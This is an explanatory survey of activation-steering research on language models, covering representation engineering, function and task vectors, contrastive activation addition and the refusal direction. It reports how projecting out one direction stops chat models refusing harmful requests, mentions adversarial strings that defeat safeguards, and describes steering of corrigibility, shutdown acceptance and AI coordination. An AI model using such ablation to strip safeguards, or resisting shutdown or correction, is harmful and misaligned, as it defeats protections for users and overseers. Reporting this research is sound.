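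The piece-wise operation was meant for harmful requests, because always adding a harmfulness vector might make a model treat everything as harmful. Zou and colleagues tested both operations on Vicuna-13B with 250 harmful and 250 harmless instructions. When they appended a nonsense string designed to defeat the model's safeguards, the unsteered model refused 16 per cent of the harmful instructions. Plain addition raised this to 81 per cent and the piece-wise operation to 83 per cent. Both also made the model refuse more harmless instructions. Without the string, it followed 94 per cent of these when unsteered, 86 per cent with addition and 88 per cent with the piece-wise operation.

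### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues also set out what researchers should test before claiming that a direction represents a concept.

| Evidence | Experiment | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predict the concept from the activity, including on unfamiliar data | The activity accompanies the concept |
| Manipulation | Strengthen or suppress the activity and compare with a baseline | The activity affects behaviour |
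| Termination | Remove the activity and measure the loss of performance | The activity is necessary |
| Recovery | Remove the concept completely, then restore only this activity | The activity is sufficient |

"Representation Engineering" applied the first three tests to utility, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is, in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. The manipulation test cut 250 scenarios short, had the model continue each one twice, once with the utility direction added and once with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive. The termination test projected the direction out and measured how far accuracy fell.

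The methods ranked differently on the three tests. The weights of a logistic regression probe predicted utility best but hardly changed the model's text when used for steering, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that probe weights steer poorly. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss. PCA did well on all three tests, and the mean difference between high-utility and low-utility examples did best overall.

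The paper reports no recovery test, and most of its other experiments concern correlation and manipulation. Better-known termination evidence came in 2024, when work on refusal showed that projecting out one direction stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests. Work on function vectors in late 2023 came closer to a recovery test. Researchers left the worked examples out of a prompt, added a vector computed from such examples, and measured how much of the model's task performance returned. Zou and colleagues had described a slightly different test, which first removes the concept from the model, whereas here the information was missing only from the prompt.

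### What later work kept

Later work kept the vocabulary of representation engineering. The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* still divides the field into reading and control, and community code, such as that in vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, presents the method as adding a "control vector". Addition and projection remained the usual operators. Later work also kept the practice of recording activations under two opposite instructions, which persona vectors rely on.

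Later work mostly replaced principal components with the mean difference. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a network that generates particle-physics data, calls the mean difference the most common way to build a steering vector in language models. Researchers still include LAT in comparisons. In one of these, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), no activation method beat prompting on the balance between effect and side effects.

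Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical argument for the change. They prove that adding the mean difference to every negative activation brings the activations closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. The proof concerns distances between activations, however, and a smaller distance need not produce better text.

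Im and Li also tested the mean difference and PCA on seven behaviours in a 7B Llama chat model, using two-option questions. The mean difference was more accurate on all seven, averaging about 75 per cent against 53 for PCA. The comparison may be unfair to LAT, because their formula leaves out the alternating signs. They point out that if every pair differed by the same vector, PCA would have no variation to find. With alternating signs, it would find that vector's direction exactly. Still, the utility tests in the original paper had already favoured the mean difference, which also avoids PCA's problem of picking out whatever varies most.

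PCA still has an advantage in some other settings. *SwordBench* (2026) tests steering on image representations. LAT was among the few methods that steered perfectly on its task with artificial watermarks, and ordinary PCA led on its task with corrupted images.

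## Function vectors and in-context vectors, from late 2023

Turner, Li, Zou and their colleagues all began with a property they wanted to change or monitor. In late 2023, other groups found similar vectors while studying in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, given the prompt "big → small, hot → cold, fast →", a language model will usually answer "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. These groups wanted to know whether the model represents the task separately from the examples. If it does, inserting that representation while the model processes a prompt without examples should make it perform the task.

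### Finding the heads that carry a task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) started with a simple test on GPT-J. They averaged the last token's activation over many prompts with examples of antonyms, then added the average to the model's activation on a prompt that contained only a new word. Adding it at layer 12 produced the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time.

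To get a stronger effect, they looked for the parts of the model that supply the task information. They considered only attention heads, because heads carry information from earlier tokens to the last one. GPT-J has 448 of them. For antonyms, the procedure is as follows.

1. Collect 100 prompts that the model answers correctly, each with ten antonym pairs followed by a new word.
2. Record every head's output at the last token and average it over the 100 prompts.
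3. Make 25 corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "big" might be paired with "cold". The examples no longer show a consistent task, and the model is less likely to answer correctly.
4. Run the corrupted prompts again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 2, and measure how much the probability of the right antonym rises. Do this for every head.
5. Repeat the measurement on other tasks (18 in all for GPT-J), average each head's effect over the tasks, and keep the ten heads with the largest effects.
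6. Add up the average outputs of those ten heads on the antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
7. Give the model a new word without examples, and add the function vector to the last token's activation at layer 9 of 28.

In symbols, the effect of head j in step 4 and the function vector v in step 6 are:

effect(j) = p(right answer | corrupted prompt, head j replaced) − p(right answer | corrupted prompt)

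v = Σ āⱼ, summed over the chosen heads

Here āⱼ is the average output of head j on the antonym prompts. Even the strongest single head in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points on average. Every task uses the same ten heads, and only their average outputs differ between tasks.

Li and colleagues had also selected heads for inference-time intervention, but they chose them by probe accuracy. Replacing a head's output is a stricter test, since a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Function vectors also differ from most steering vectors because nothing is subtracted from the average. The contrast between good and corrupted prompts is used only to choose the heads.

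### What function vectors could do

Todd and colleagues built more than 40 simple tasks and focused on six: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English to French, past tenses and plurals. The table gives average accuracy on these six, counting only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so the percentages show how much of the model's in-context ability the vector reproduces.

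| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vectors worked much better with shuffled examples than with none, probably because even shuffled examples show the model what format and kind of answer to produce. On 34 further tasks, when the models were given the vector but no examples, accuracy was 46.1 per cent for GPT-J and 74.2 per cent for Llama 2.

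The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the opening "The word 'x', means", with various words in place of x. Adding the vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent. For "limitless", the unsteered model wrote "without limits" and the steered model wrote "finite".

Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a computation in later layers instead of supplying the answer. An antonym vector v can't work by word2vec-style arithmetic, because adding it would have to turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", which is possible only if v is zero. Function vectors also have almost no effect in the last layers, where a simple push towards certain words should still work. When the team replaced the antonym vector with one built to favour the same 100 top words, accuracy was 4.8 per cent, against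 48.2 per cent for the original.

### Combining vectors

Todd and colleagues then tried arithmetic on the tasks themselves. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to name the first country's capital, and a third is to copy the last item. From these vectors they built one for naming the last country's capital:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

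The table compares the combined vector with a prompt containing ten examples and with a function vector extracted in the usual way for the combined task. It also includes the same comparison for translating the last item into French.

| Task and model | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last capital, GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Last capital, Llama 2 13B | 86% | 73% | 37% |
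| Last capital, Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Last item in French, GPT-J | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Last item in French, Llama 2 13B | 75% | 32% | 12% |
| Last item in French, Llama 2 70B | 84% | 13% | 17% |

On GPT-J, the combined vector beat the extracted one on seven of eight such tasks, and beat the ten examples on three. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may rely on separate mechanisms, which would explain why adding the vectors sometimes works. However, the drop to 37 per cent on the 13B model, when the same sum worked well on both a smaller and a larger model, makes it hard to predict when addition will work.

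### Task vectors and in-context vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted a vector without searching for heads. They showed the model a few examples followed by a dummy query, such as "plum →", and recorded the final arrow's activation at one layer. Then they ran the model on a real query and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the recorded one. The recorded activation can't contain the answer to the real query, because it comes from a different query. They called this activation a task vector, a name already used for directions in a model's parameters.

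They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and used separate questions to choose the layer. With the transplanted activation, or task vector, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they reached with examples. Without examples or a vector, their accuracy was only 10 to 20 per cent. On antonyms, LLaMA-13B scored 19 per cent with neither, 74 per cent with the task vector and 80 per cent with examples.

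The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples demonstrated returning the last item of a list, but Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for returning the first item, the model returned the first item 78 per cent of the time. So in ordinary in-context learning, the model probably relies more on the activation at the position where they inserted the vector than on processing the examples again.

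Liu, Ye and colleagues introduced in-context vectors in November 2023, with a method much closer to representation engineering. It takes pairs of texts, such as a rude sentence and its polite version, and computes the difference between their activations. The vector is the principal direction of these differences, and the method adds it at every layer and every token.

In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared in-context vectors with function vectors, mainly on Llama 2-Chat 7B. Function vectors did better on all four tasks with an exact answer: antonyms, synonyms, capitalisation and capitals. On capitalisation, the model scored 28.8 per cent unsteered and 97.1 per cent with the function vector. With an in-context vector built from pairs in Liu's format, it scored only 25.9 per cent. Rewriting the pairs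 as questions with right and random answers raised this to 66.5 per cent, so the performance of in-context vectors depends heavily on how the researcher formats the examples.

In-context vectors did better at changing tone. When asked to turn a negative review positive, the model succeeded 23.8 per cent of the time without steering, 15.4 per cent with the function vector and 86.5 per cent with the best in-context vector. The last figure overstates the method's success, because Brumley and colleagues left very repetitive outputs out of the score and accepted a vector as long as they could score at least 60 per cent of its outputs. Even so, the outputs became much more repetitive on their measure of fluency. Pairs in Liu's format gave more fluent text but weaker steering.

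They also found a likely reason function vectors fail at tone. Function vectors worked well on tasks where the top 20 heads had a large total effect in the replacement test, and poorly where it was small. A user could measure this effect before relying on a vector, although the finding rests on only a few tasks. Adding the function vector at two middle layers instead of one earlier layer improved its results on tone by up to 21 per cent, so the vector did contain some of the relevant information.

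### The retest on 36 models

The original experiments covered a handful of models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation to and from four languages. (They left two families, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, out of the task-vector tests for technical reasons.)

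They tried every layer for each combination of model and task. For function vectors, they also varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and the coefficient from 0.5 to 64. They then compared the best accuracy without examples to the model's accuracy with five examples. The table gives the share of combinations that reached each level.

| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default heads and coefficient | Function vector, full search | Task vector |
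|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

These shares can't be converted into a count of models on which the vectors worked, because results varied between tasks on the same model. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Results for function vectors showed almost no pattern, except that many models responded poorly on tasks that involved translating out of English. Even the default column uses the best layer for each combination, so someone who had to choose the layer in advance would get worse results.

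The retest contradicts the original function vector results less than it might seem to, because Todd and colleagues' GPT-J vectors reproduced more than half of the model's in-context ability on only two of their six main tasks, and none reached 90 per cent. Task vectors fell further short of their original results. In Hendel and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-13B, they reached 90 per cent of the model's accuracy with examples in the prompt on 10 of the 18 tasks, compared with about a third of the combinations in the retest. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

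Da Silva and colleagues argue that the methods rest on assumptions that don't hold across models. One assumption behind the use of function vectors is that a few attention heads carry the task. On Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the model's total. Translation out of English also needed more heads than other tasks, and models trained further after pretraining, such as chat models, needed more heads too.

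Both methods also depend on the model responding at some layer. Some models responded at none, and for the rest the best layer varied widely with the model and the task. The default coefficient of 1 was also wrong for many models. Post-training helped function vectors on average but hurt task vectors, even though both methods are meant to capture the same thing.

The team compared the models' layers, heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features but did not find what caused the differences. Training may matter, since *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models trained from scratch form task vectors only if the input format is suitable and the model has enough capacity. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors and task vectors capture similar information, but in its experiments on the newer Gemma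 3 models, function vectors did not trigger tasks, even with heads chosen separately for each task.

### How the two lines of work meet

Function and task vectors specify an operation, and researchers usually insert them at a single token just before the answer. Behavioural steering usually shifts a tendency, such as honesty, across a whole answer. Success is easy to check when the answer is one word, but someone steering for honesty has to decide what counts as honest.

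At first the two lines of work had little contact. Todd and colleagues cite activation addition, inference-time intervention and representation engineering in a single sentence on related work, but don't take contrast pairs or mean differences from them. Hendel and colleagues cite no steering papers. A later paper on behavioural vectors, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), lists both the Todd and Hendel papers among the successes of steering in simple settings.

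Researchers studying in-context learning still use these extraction procedures. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses both function vectors and task vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chooses the heads differently, ranking them by how far their output on task prompts departs from their usual output on general text. This measure is close to a mean difference for each head and doesn't require the replacement test.

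*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) borrows from function vector work to study a behaviour. It computes the mean difference in activations between prompts that contain a user's wrong suggestion and neutral versions of the same prompts. It then adds a multiple of this vector only at the last prompt token, where function vectors are also added. It chooses the sign of the coefficient by trial, without assuming that subtracting the vector would make the model less sycophantic.

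Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, go further and put examples and steering into one equation. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief that it should act out a certain persona. The belief takes the form of log odds, the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against:

log odds = starting log odds + evidence from examples + shift from steering

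Examples in the prompt add evidence, each counting for less than the one before, while steering changes where the model starts. Suppose the log odds of a behaviour start at −4, a probability of about 2 per cent. Adding 3 through either examples or steering raises the probability to 27 per cent. Using both brings the log odds to 2 and the probability to 88 per cent. A small change in either can therefore change the probability sharply when the log odds are already near zero.

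They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, using mean-difference vectors and up to 128 examples. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. After fitting the equation at some steering strengths, they predicted the model's answers at others, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The setting was favourable because they chose behaviours they expected the model to pick up within 128 examples, and each answer was a single word. These results don't establish whether the same equation can predict when a longer steered answer will lose its fluency.

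## Contrastive activation addition, December 2023

While other groups were extracting vectors for tasks, some of the people behind activation addition were trying to make behavioural steering more reliable. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and four colleagues (2023), including Turner, wrote that the older method didn't work consistently across behaviours, was sensitive to the prompt, and had been tested only on GPT-2-XL. Turner and colleagues later added newer models in a revision of their original paper.

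Their replacement, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages over hundreds of contrast pairs, so accidental differences in any one pair matter much less. The version published at a computational linguistics conference appears under the lead author's earlier surname, as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).

### From one pair to hundreds

Each pair comes from a question with two possible answers. In one question about corrigibility, the model can consent to a change that would make it use more slang (option A) or refuse it (option B). The researchers append "A" to one copy of the question and "B" to another, run both through the model, and record the residual stream activations at the letter. The steering vector is the average, over all pairs, of the activations for the answer that shows the behaviour minus those for the answer that doesn't.

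The model has read both options by the time it reaches the answer letter, so its activation there can reflect the content of the answer it has apparently just given. When Panickssery and colleagues chose the letter themselves and let Llama 2 continue, it typically justified that answer, even when its normal response would have contradicted it.

During generation, contrastive activation addition adds the vector at one layer to every token after the user's prompt, whereas activation addition changed the activations at the beginning of the prompt. It also scales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, so a coefficient of 1 changes the activations by the same amount for each behaviour.

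Earlier methods already used the mean difference between activations. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) applies it to the whole residual stream, so it does not need the search for attention heads that Li and colleagues needed. The two prompts in each pair differ by a single token.

### Cancelling the letter

The difference between the two activations at that token also includes the difference between "A" and "B". To correct for this, "A" is the positive answer in half the questions and "B" in the other half.

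Suppose the behaviour contributes (1, 0) to each difference and the letter contributes (0, 4) when the positive answer is "A". The differences are then (1, 4) for half of the pairs and (1, −4) for the rest, and they average (1, 0). The letter's contribution disappears even though it was four times as large. If a share p of the positive answers are "A", the average is:

v = behaviour + (2p − 1) × letter

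With p = 0.6, a fifth of the letter's contribution remains, which in this example is nearly as large as the behaviour itself.

Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions using PCA to check whether a dataset captured more than the answer letter. The points always separated by letter. In useful datasets they also separated by behaviour, starting about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation by behaviour was absent at layer 9 and clear at layer 10.

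Balancing the data doesn't guarantee that the model will respond equally to both letters. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that some models are easier to steer towards a particular answer position or token. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which tests CAA on four models, therefore scores the answer that matches the behaviour against the opposite answer, regardless of which letter each one has.

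### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

The team tested the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Most of the questions came from evaluations that Anthropic published in 2022, and GPT-4 wrote new ones for hallucination and refusal. The team used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each vector and kept 50 further questions per behaviour for testing.

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7B model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13B model. These layers were chosen using the test questions, which could inflate the results, but the risk is small because steering was strongest around the same layer for nearly all the behaviours.

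The table shows results from two tests, both with steering at layer 13. In the multiple-choice test, the score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. In the free-text test, the model answers without seeing any options, and GPT-4 rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the answer shows the behaviour. The paper calls "accepting shutdown" "survival instinct", although a high score means the model does not resist being switched off.

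| Behaviour | 13B, choice, −1 | 13B, choice, 0 | 13B, choice, +1 | 7B, free text, −1 | 7B, free text, 0 | 7B, free text, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
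| Accepting shutdown | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

On the 13B model, CAA consistently steered six of the seven behaviours in multiple-choice tests, although Panickssery and colleagues conclude that it steers all seven. The exception was sycophancy, where adding the vector and subtracting it both lowered the score. The same happened on the 7B model, where adding the vector lowered sycophancy from 0.69 to 0.62.

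Sycophancy scores in free text moved in the right direction, although the highest was only 1.26 out of 10. On the 7B model, the refusal vector moved the multiple-choice score from 0.42 at a multiplier of −1 to 0.89 at +1, but the free-text ratings hardly changed. So the multiple-choice test doesn't reliably show whether a vector will work in conversation.

A vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, sometimes better at earlier ones, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 17. Vectors from the base version of Llama 2, before its training as a chat assistant, also steered the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15. This is evidence that a vector can still work after further training, but the two models share an architecture and most of their training.

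### Added to prompts and fine-tuning

On the 13B model, the team compared steering with system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. Each behaviour had one prompt encouraging it and one discouraging it, usually a single sentence long. The vector alone raised the score more than the encouraging prompt did for four of the seven behaviours. Using both raised the score above the prompt alone for five behaviours, for example from 0.52 to 0.87 for hallucination and from 0.81 to 0.94 for preferring immediate reward. For sycophancy and refusal, the combination scored lower than the prompt alone.

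Some of the prompts were weak baselines. The one telling the model to hallucinate a lot slightly reduced hallucination, from 0.54 to 0.52. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have had a larger effect, but argue that steering is more reliable because it needs no manual prompt writing. Steering also needed tuning, though, since they tried every layer and a range of coefficients before choosing their settings.

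To compare steering with fine-tuning, the researchers trained the 7B model on the same multiple-choice questions, once towards each behaviour and once away from it, then rated its free-text answers. For three of the seven behaviours (corrigibility, hallucination and preferring immediate reward), steering moved the ratings further than fine-tuning alone in both directions.

Using both methods always gave the highest rating for these three, but it gave the lowest only for corrigibility, where subtracting the vector alone gave 2.30, fine-tuning alone 1.60 and the combination 0.96. For hallucination, subtracting the vector from the original model gave 2.60, while the combination gave 3.02. Fine-tuning against hallucination had raised the rating from 3.28 to 3.96, so part of the vector's effect was to reverse that increase.

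The paper also reports that fine-tuning towards sycophancy did not carry over from multiple choice to free text, where the model's rating was 0. However, that model gave the sycophantic answer to only 44 per cent of held-out multiple-choice questions, so it had not learned the behaviour even in the format it was trained on. The team did not tune the training settings and expected tuning to reduce steering's advantage over fine-tuning.

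### Side effects

To check whether steering made the model lose knowledge, Panickssery and colleagues took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU and rewrote them with two options. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Steering with coefficients of 1 and −1 gave averages between 0.57 and 0.65, a change the team considers insignificant. But guessing would give 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which had the worst result, removed nearly half of the model's advantage over chance.

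Larger coefficients reduced the quality of free text, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so the team limited the range. The paper doesn't measure this decline at each strength, so new users have to find the usable range themselves. The team suspects that adding the vector at every token limits how strong it can be, and suggests steering fewer, better-chosen tokens.

### Does steering generalise better than training?

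*Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) was posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, on 2 January 2024. It made the stronger claim that adding a single vector outperformed fine-tuning at making answers more or less sycophantic. Alex Turner, who wrote the post, based this on an experiment in which the team fine-tuned only the layer where they would otherwise add the vector. The table gives the share of the 7B model's free-text answers that another language model, Claude 2, judged sycophantic.

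| Training on multiple-choice answers | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The fine-tuned models had learned the multiple-choice task, with over 95 per cent accuracy on held-out questions, but fine-tuning raised sycophancy in free text by only 4.5 percentage points, while the steering vector raised it by 14. Together they raised it by 24.5 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, though Turner warned that this was a single data point.

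He argued that a model soon has little more to learn from training on one letter, because it already gives "A" nearly all the probability. CAA compares the model's activations after "A" with those after "B", and these may still differ in ways that reflect an intention to flatter. On this view, steering can extract information from the data that ordinary fine-tuning can't.

Critics on the forum replied that the original disagreement had been about reducing sycophancy. Fine-tuning against it had cut the rate to 2 per cent, and subtracting the vector as well made no difference. Turner answered that both methods had brought the rate close to zero, so the test was too easy to show whether their benefits add up, and he offered to run a harder one.

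The critics also questioned why anyone who wanted to change a model's prose would train it on answer letters instead of on prose. One suggested that giving more weight to answers the model initially rated as improbable might capture much of steering's advantage. They also objected to the claim that steering beat few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. On the 13B model, sycophantic examples seemed to increase sycophancy more than the vector did, and examples meant to reduce sycophancy also seemed to increase it. The team accepted that it should have chosen the examples more carefully.

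The critics have the better case on the general claim. In the experiment, a vector transferred better than letter-based training for one behaviour in one direction. But in the paper's free-text results, fine-tuning towards a behaviour raised the rating more than adding the vector did for five of the seven behaviours, at least at a coefficient of 1. Turner wrote that he expected the method to work as well on frontier models, but later added a note to his own copy of the post saying he had been wrong.

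### Steering without an opposite

The forum discussion also raised doubts about whether pairing the examples mattered. Turner pointed out that in-context vectors had worked with unmatched examples, which persuaded one critic that, at least in some cases, most of the effect did not come from the pairs. In CAA, once the examples are fixed, shuffling the pairs does not change the vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing still helps because it puts the same questions in both groups, so the topic and wording cancel out.

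Some properties have no obvious opposite to put in the second group. A researcher who wants fantasy stories would struggle to say what the reverse of fantasy is. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, also published in December, replaced the opposite examples with ordinary text:

v = average activation on target text − average activation on general text

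They start from the observation that a model's activations do not spread evenly around zero but share a large offset. They write each activation on the target text as:

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + nᵢ

Here f is the direction of the target property, αᵢ is its strength in that activation, b is the shared offset, and nᵢ is everything particular to that activation. If the nᵢ average to roughly zero over many examples, the average activation is roughly αf + b, where α is the average strength. The average on general text is roughly b, so subtracting it from the first average leaves roughly αf. CAA also removes b, since b appears in both of its averages.

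Without this step, the offset can outweigh the property. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2-XL's activations on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then checked which words each average favoured at layer 29. The top five words were the same for all three, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After mean-centring, the fantasy vector favoured "enchanted" and "mystical", while the sports vector favoured "victorious" and "triumph".

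They then had the smallest GPT-2 continue toxic comments. A mean-centred vector from affectionate text reduced toxicity more than either the uncentred version or activation addition with "Love" and "Hate". A vector from non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity, without making the text much more cheerful.

Mean-centring also improved a simple kind of function vector, the average activation on prompts with worked examples. On Todd and colleagues' six main tasks, it raised GPT-J's accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent, mostly through gains on capitals and English-to-French translation. It didn't help at every layer, and the size of the offset didn't predict which layers would benefit.

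General text controls for less than a matched opposite does. The genre stories were all short pieces by GPT-3.5, while the general text came from the web, so the vectors could capture this difference in source as well as genre. At layer 1, the words that the fantasy vector most disfavoured included "Reply", "Advertisement" and "News", which suggests that it did capture the difference in source.

Later researchers mostly kept using contrast pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* uses CAA as its steering method, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) builds its own vectors with the same difference of averages. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) needs contrast pairs for its new method and every method it compares against. It describes the pairs as simple to construct in practice, but lists the need for them as a limitation that future work should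 remove.

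## The refusal direction, from 2024

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal was one of the seven behaviours Panickssery and colleagues tried to steer, but their vector mostly changed which of two answer letters the model chose and hardly affected its free text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, including Panickssery, got a much stronger effect in free text by changing both the examples and how they chose the vector.

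### A vector chosen by its effects

The team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations just before the answer would begin. The examples contain only requests, while those in contrastive activation addition also include answer letters.

Repeating the subtraction at different layers and token positions gives many candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, which they used only for this selection. They chose by causal effect, looking for a vector that stopped refusals when removed, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible. Earlier teams had made such choices using probe accuracy or their own test questions.

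They then tested the chosen vectors on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Directional ablation made refusals much rarer, and a separate classifier found unsafe content in the answers. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

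The team counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", which is crude but probably good enough for effects this large. The number of models tested matters more, because most earlier steering results came from one or two model families, and readers couldn't tell whether an effect was specific to those models. The refusal result also showed how fragile refusal training is in open models.

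Every model still needed its own vector. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reuses the method on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and reports that the best layer and token position were different in all three.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that removing it mostly stops the models from refusing harmful requests and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

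In Zou and colleagues' terms, these are a termination test and a manipulation test. Arditi and colleagues did not run the recovery test, which is a stricter check of whether the direction is sufficient for refusal. When they added the vector on a harmless request, the rest of the model was intact, so other parts of it may have contributed to the refusal.

Neither result shows that this is the only direction that controls refusal. Removing it can stop the model from refusing even if other directions are also necessary, and adding it can make the model refuse even if adding a different direction might do the same.

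It is also unclear what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the mean difference mixes the harmfulness of the request with the refusal that follows. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger, and they present their work as an existence proof.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused, using three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for these cases grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token before the answer, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they grouped mainly by whether the model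 refused.

The team computed one direction at each position and compared the directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after rescaling both to length 1. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the activations' average similarity to the refusal direction was 0.57 on refused requests and −0.14 on accepted ones.

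Both directions could cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100 per cent. To tell the directions apart, the team asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model more likely to refuse whether or not it represents the request as harmful. The direction's name is accurate, but a monitor that used it to detect harmful requests would miss those the model is about to answer.

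### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that work. They used gradient descent to find vectors that cause refusal when added, stop it when removed, and leave answers to harmless requests alone. They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few basis directions at right angles to one another, with no negative weights:

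r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

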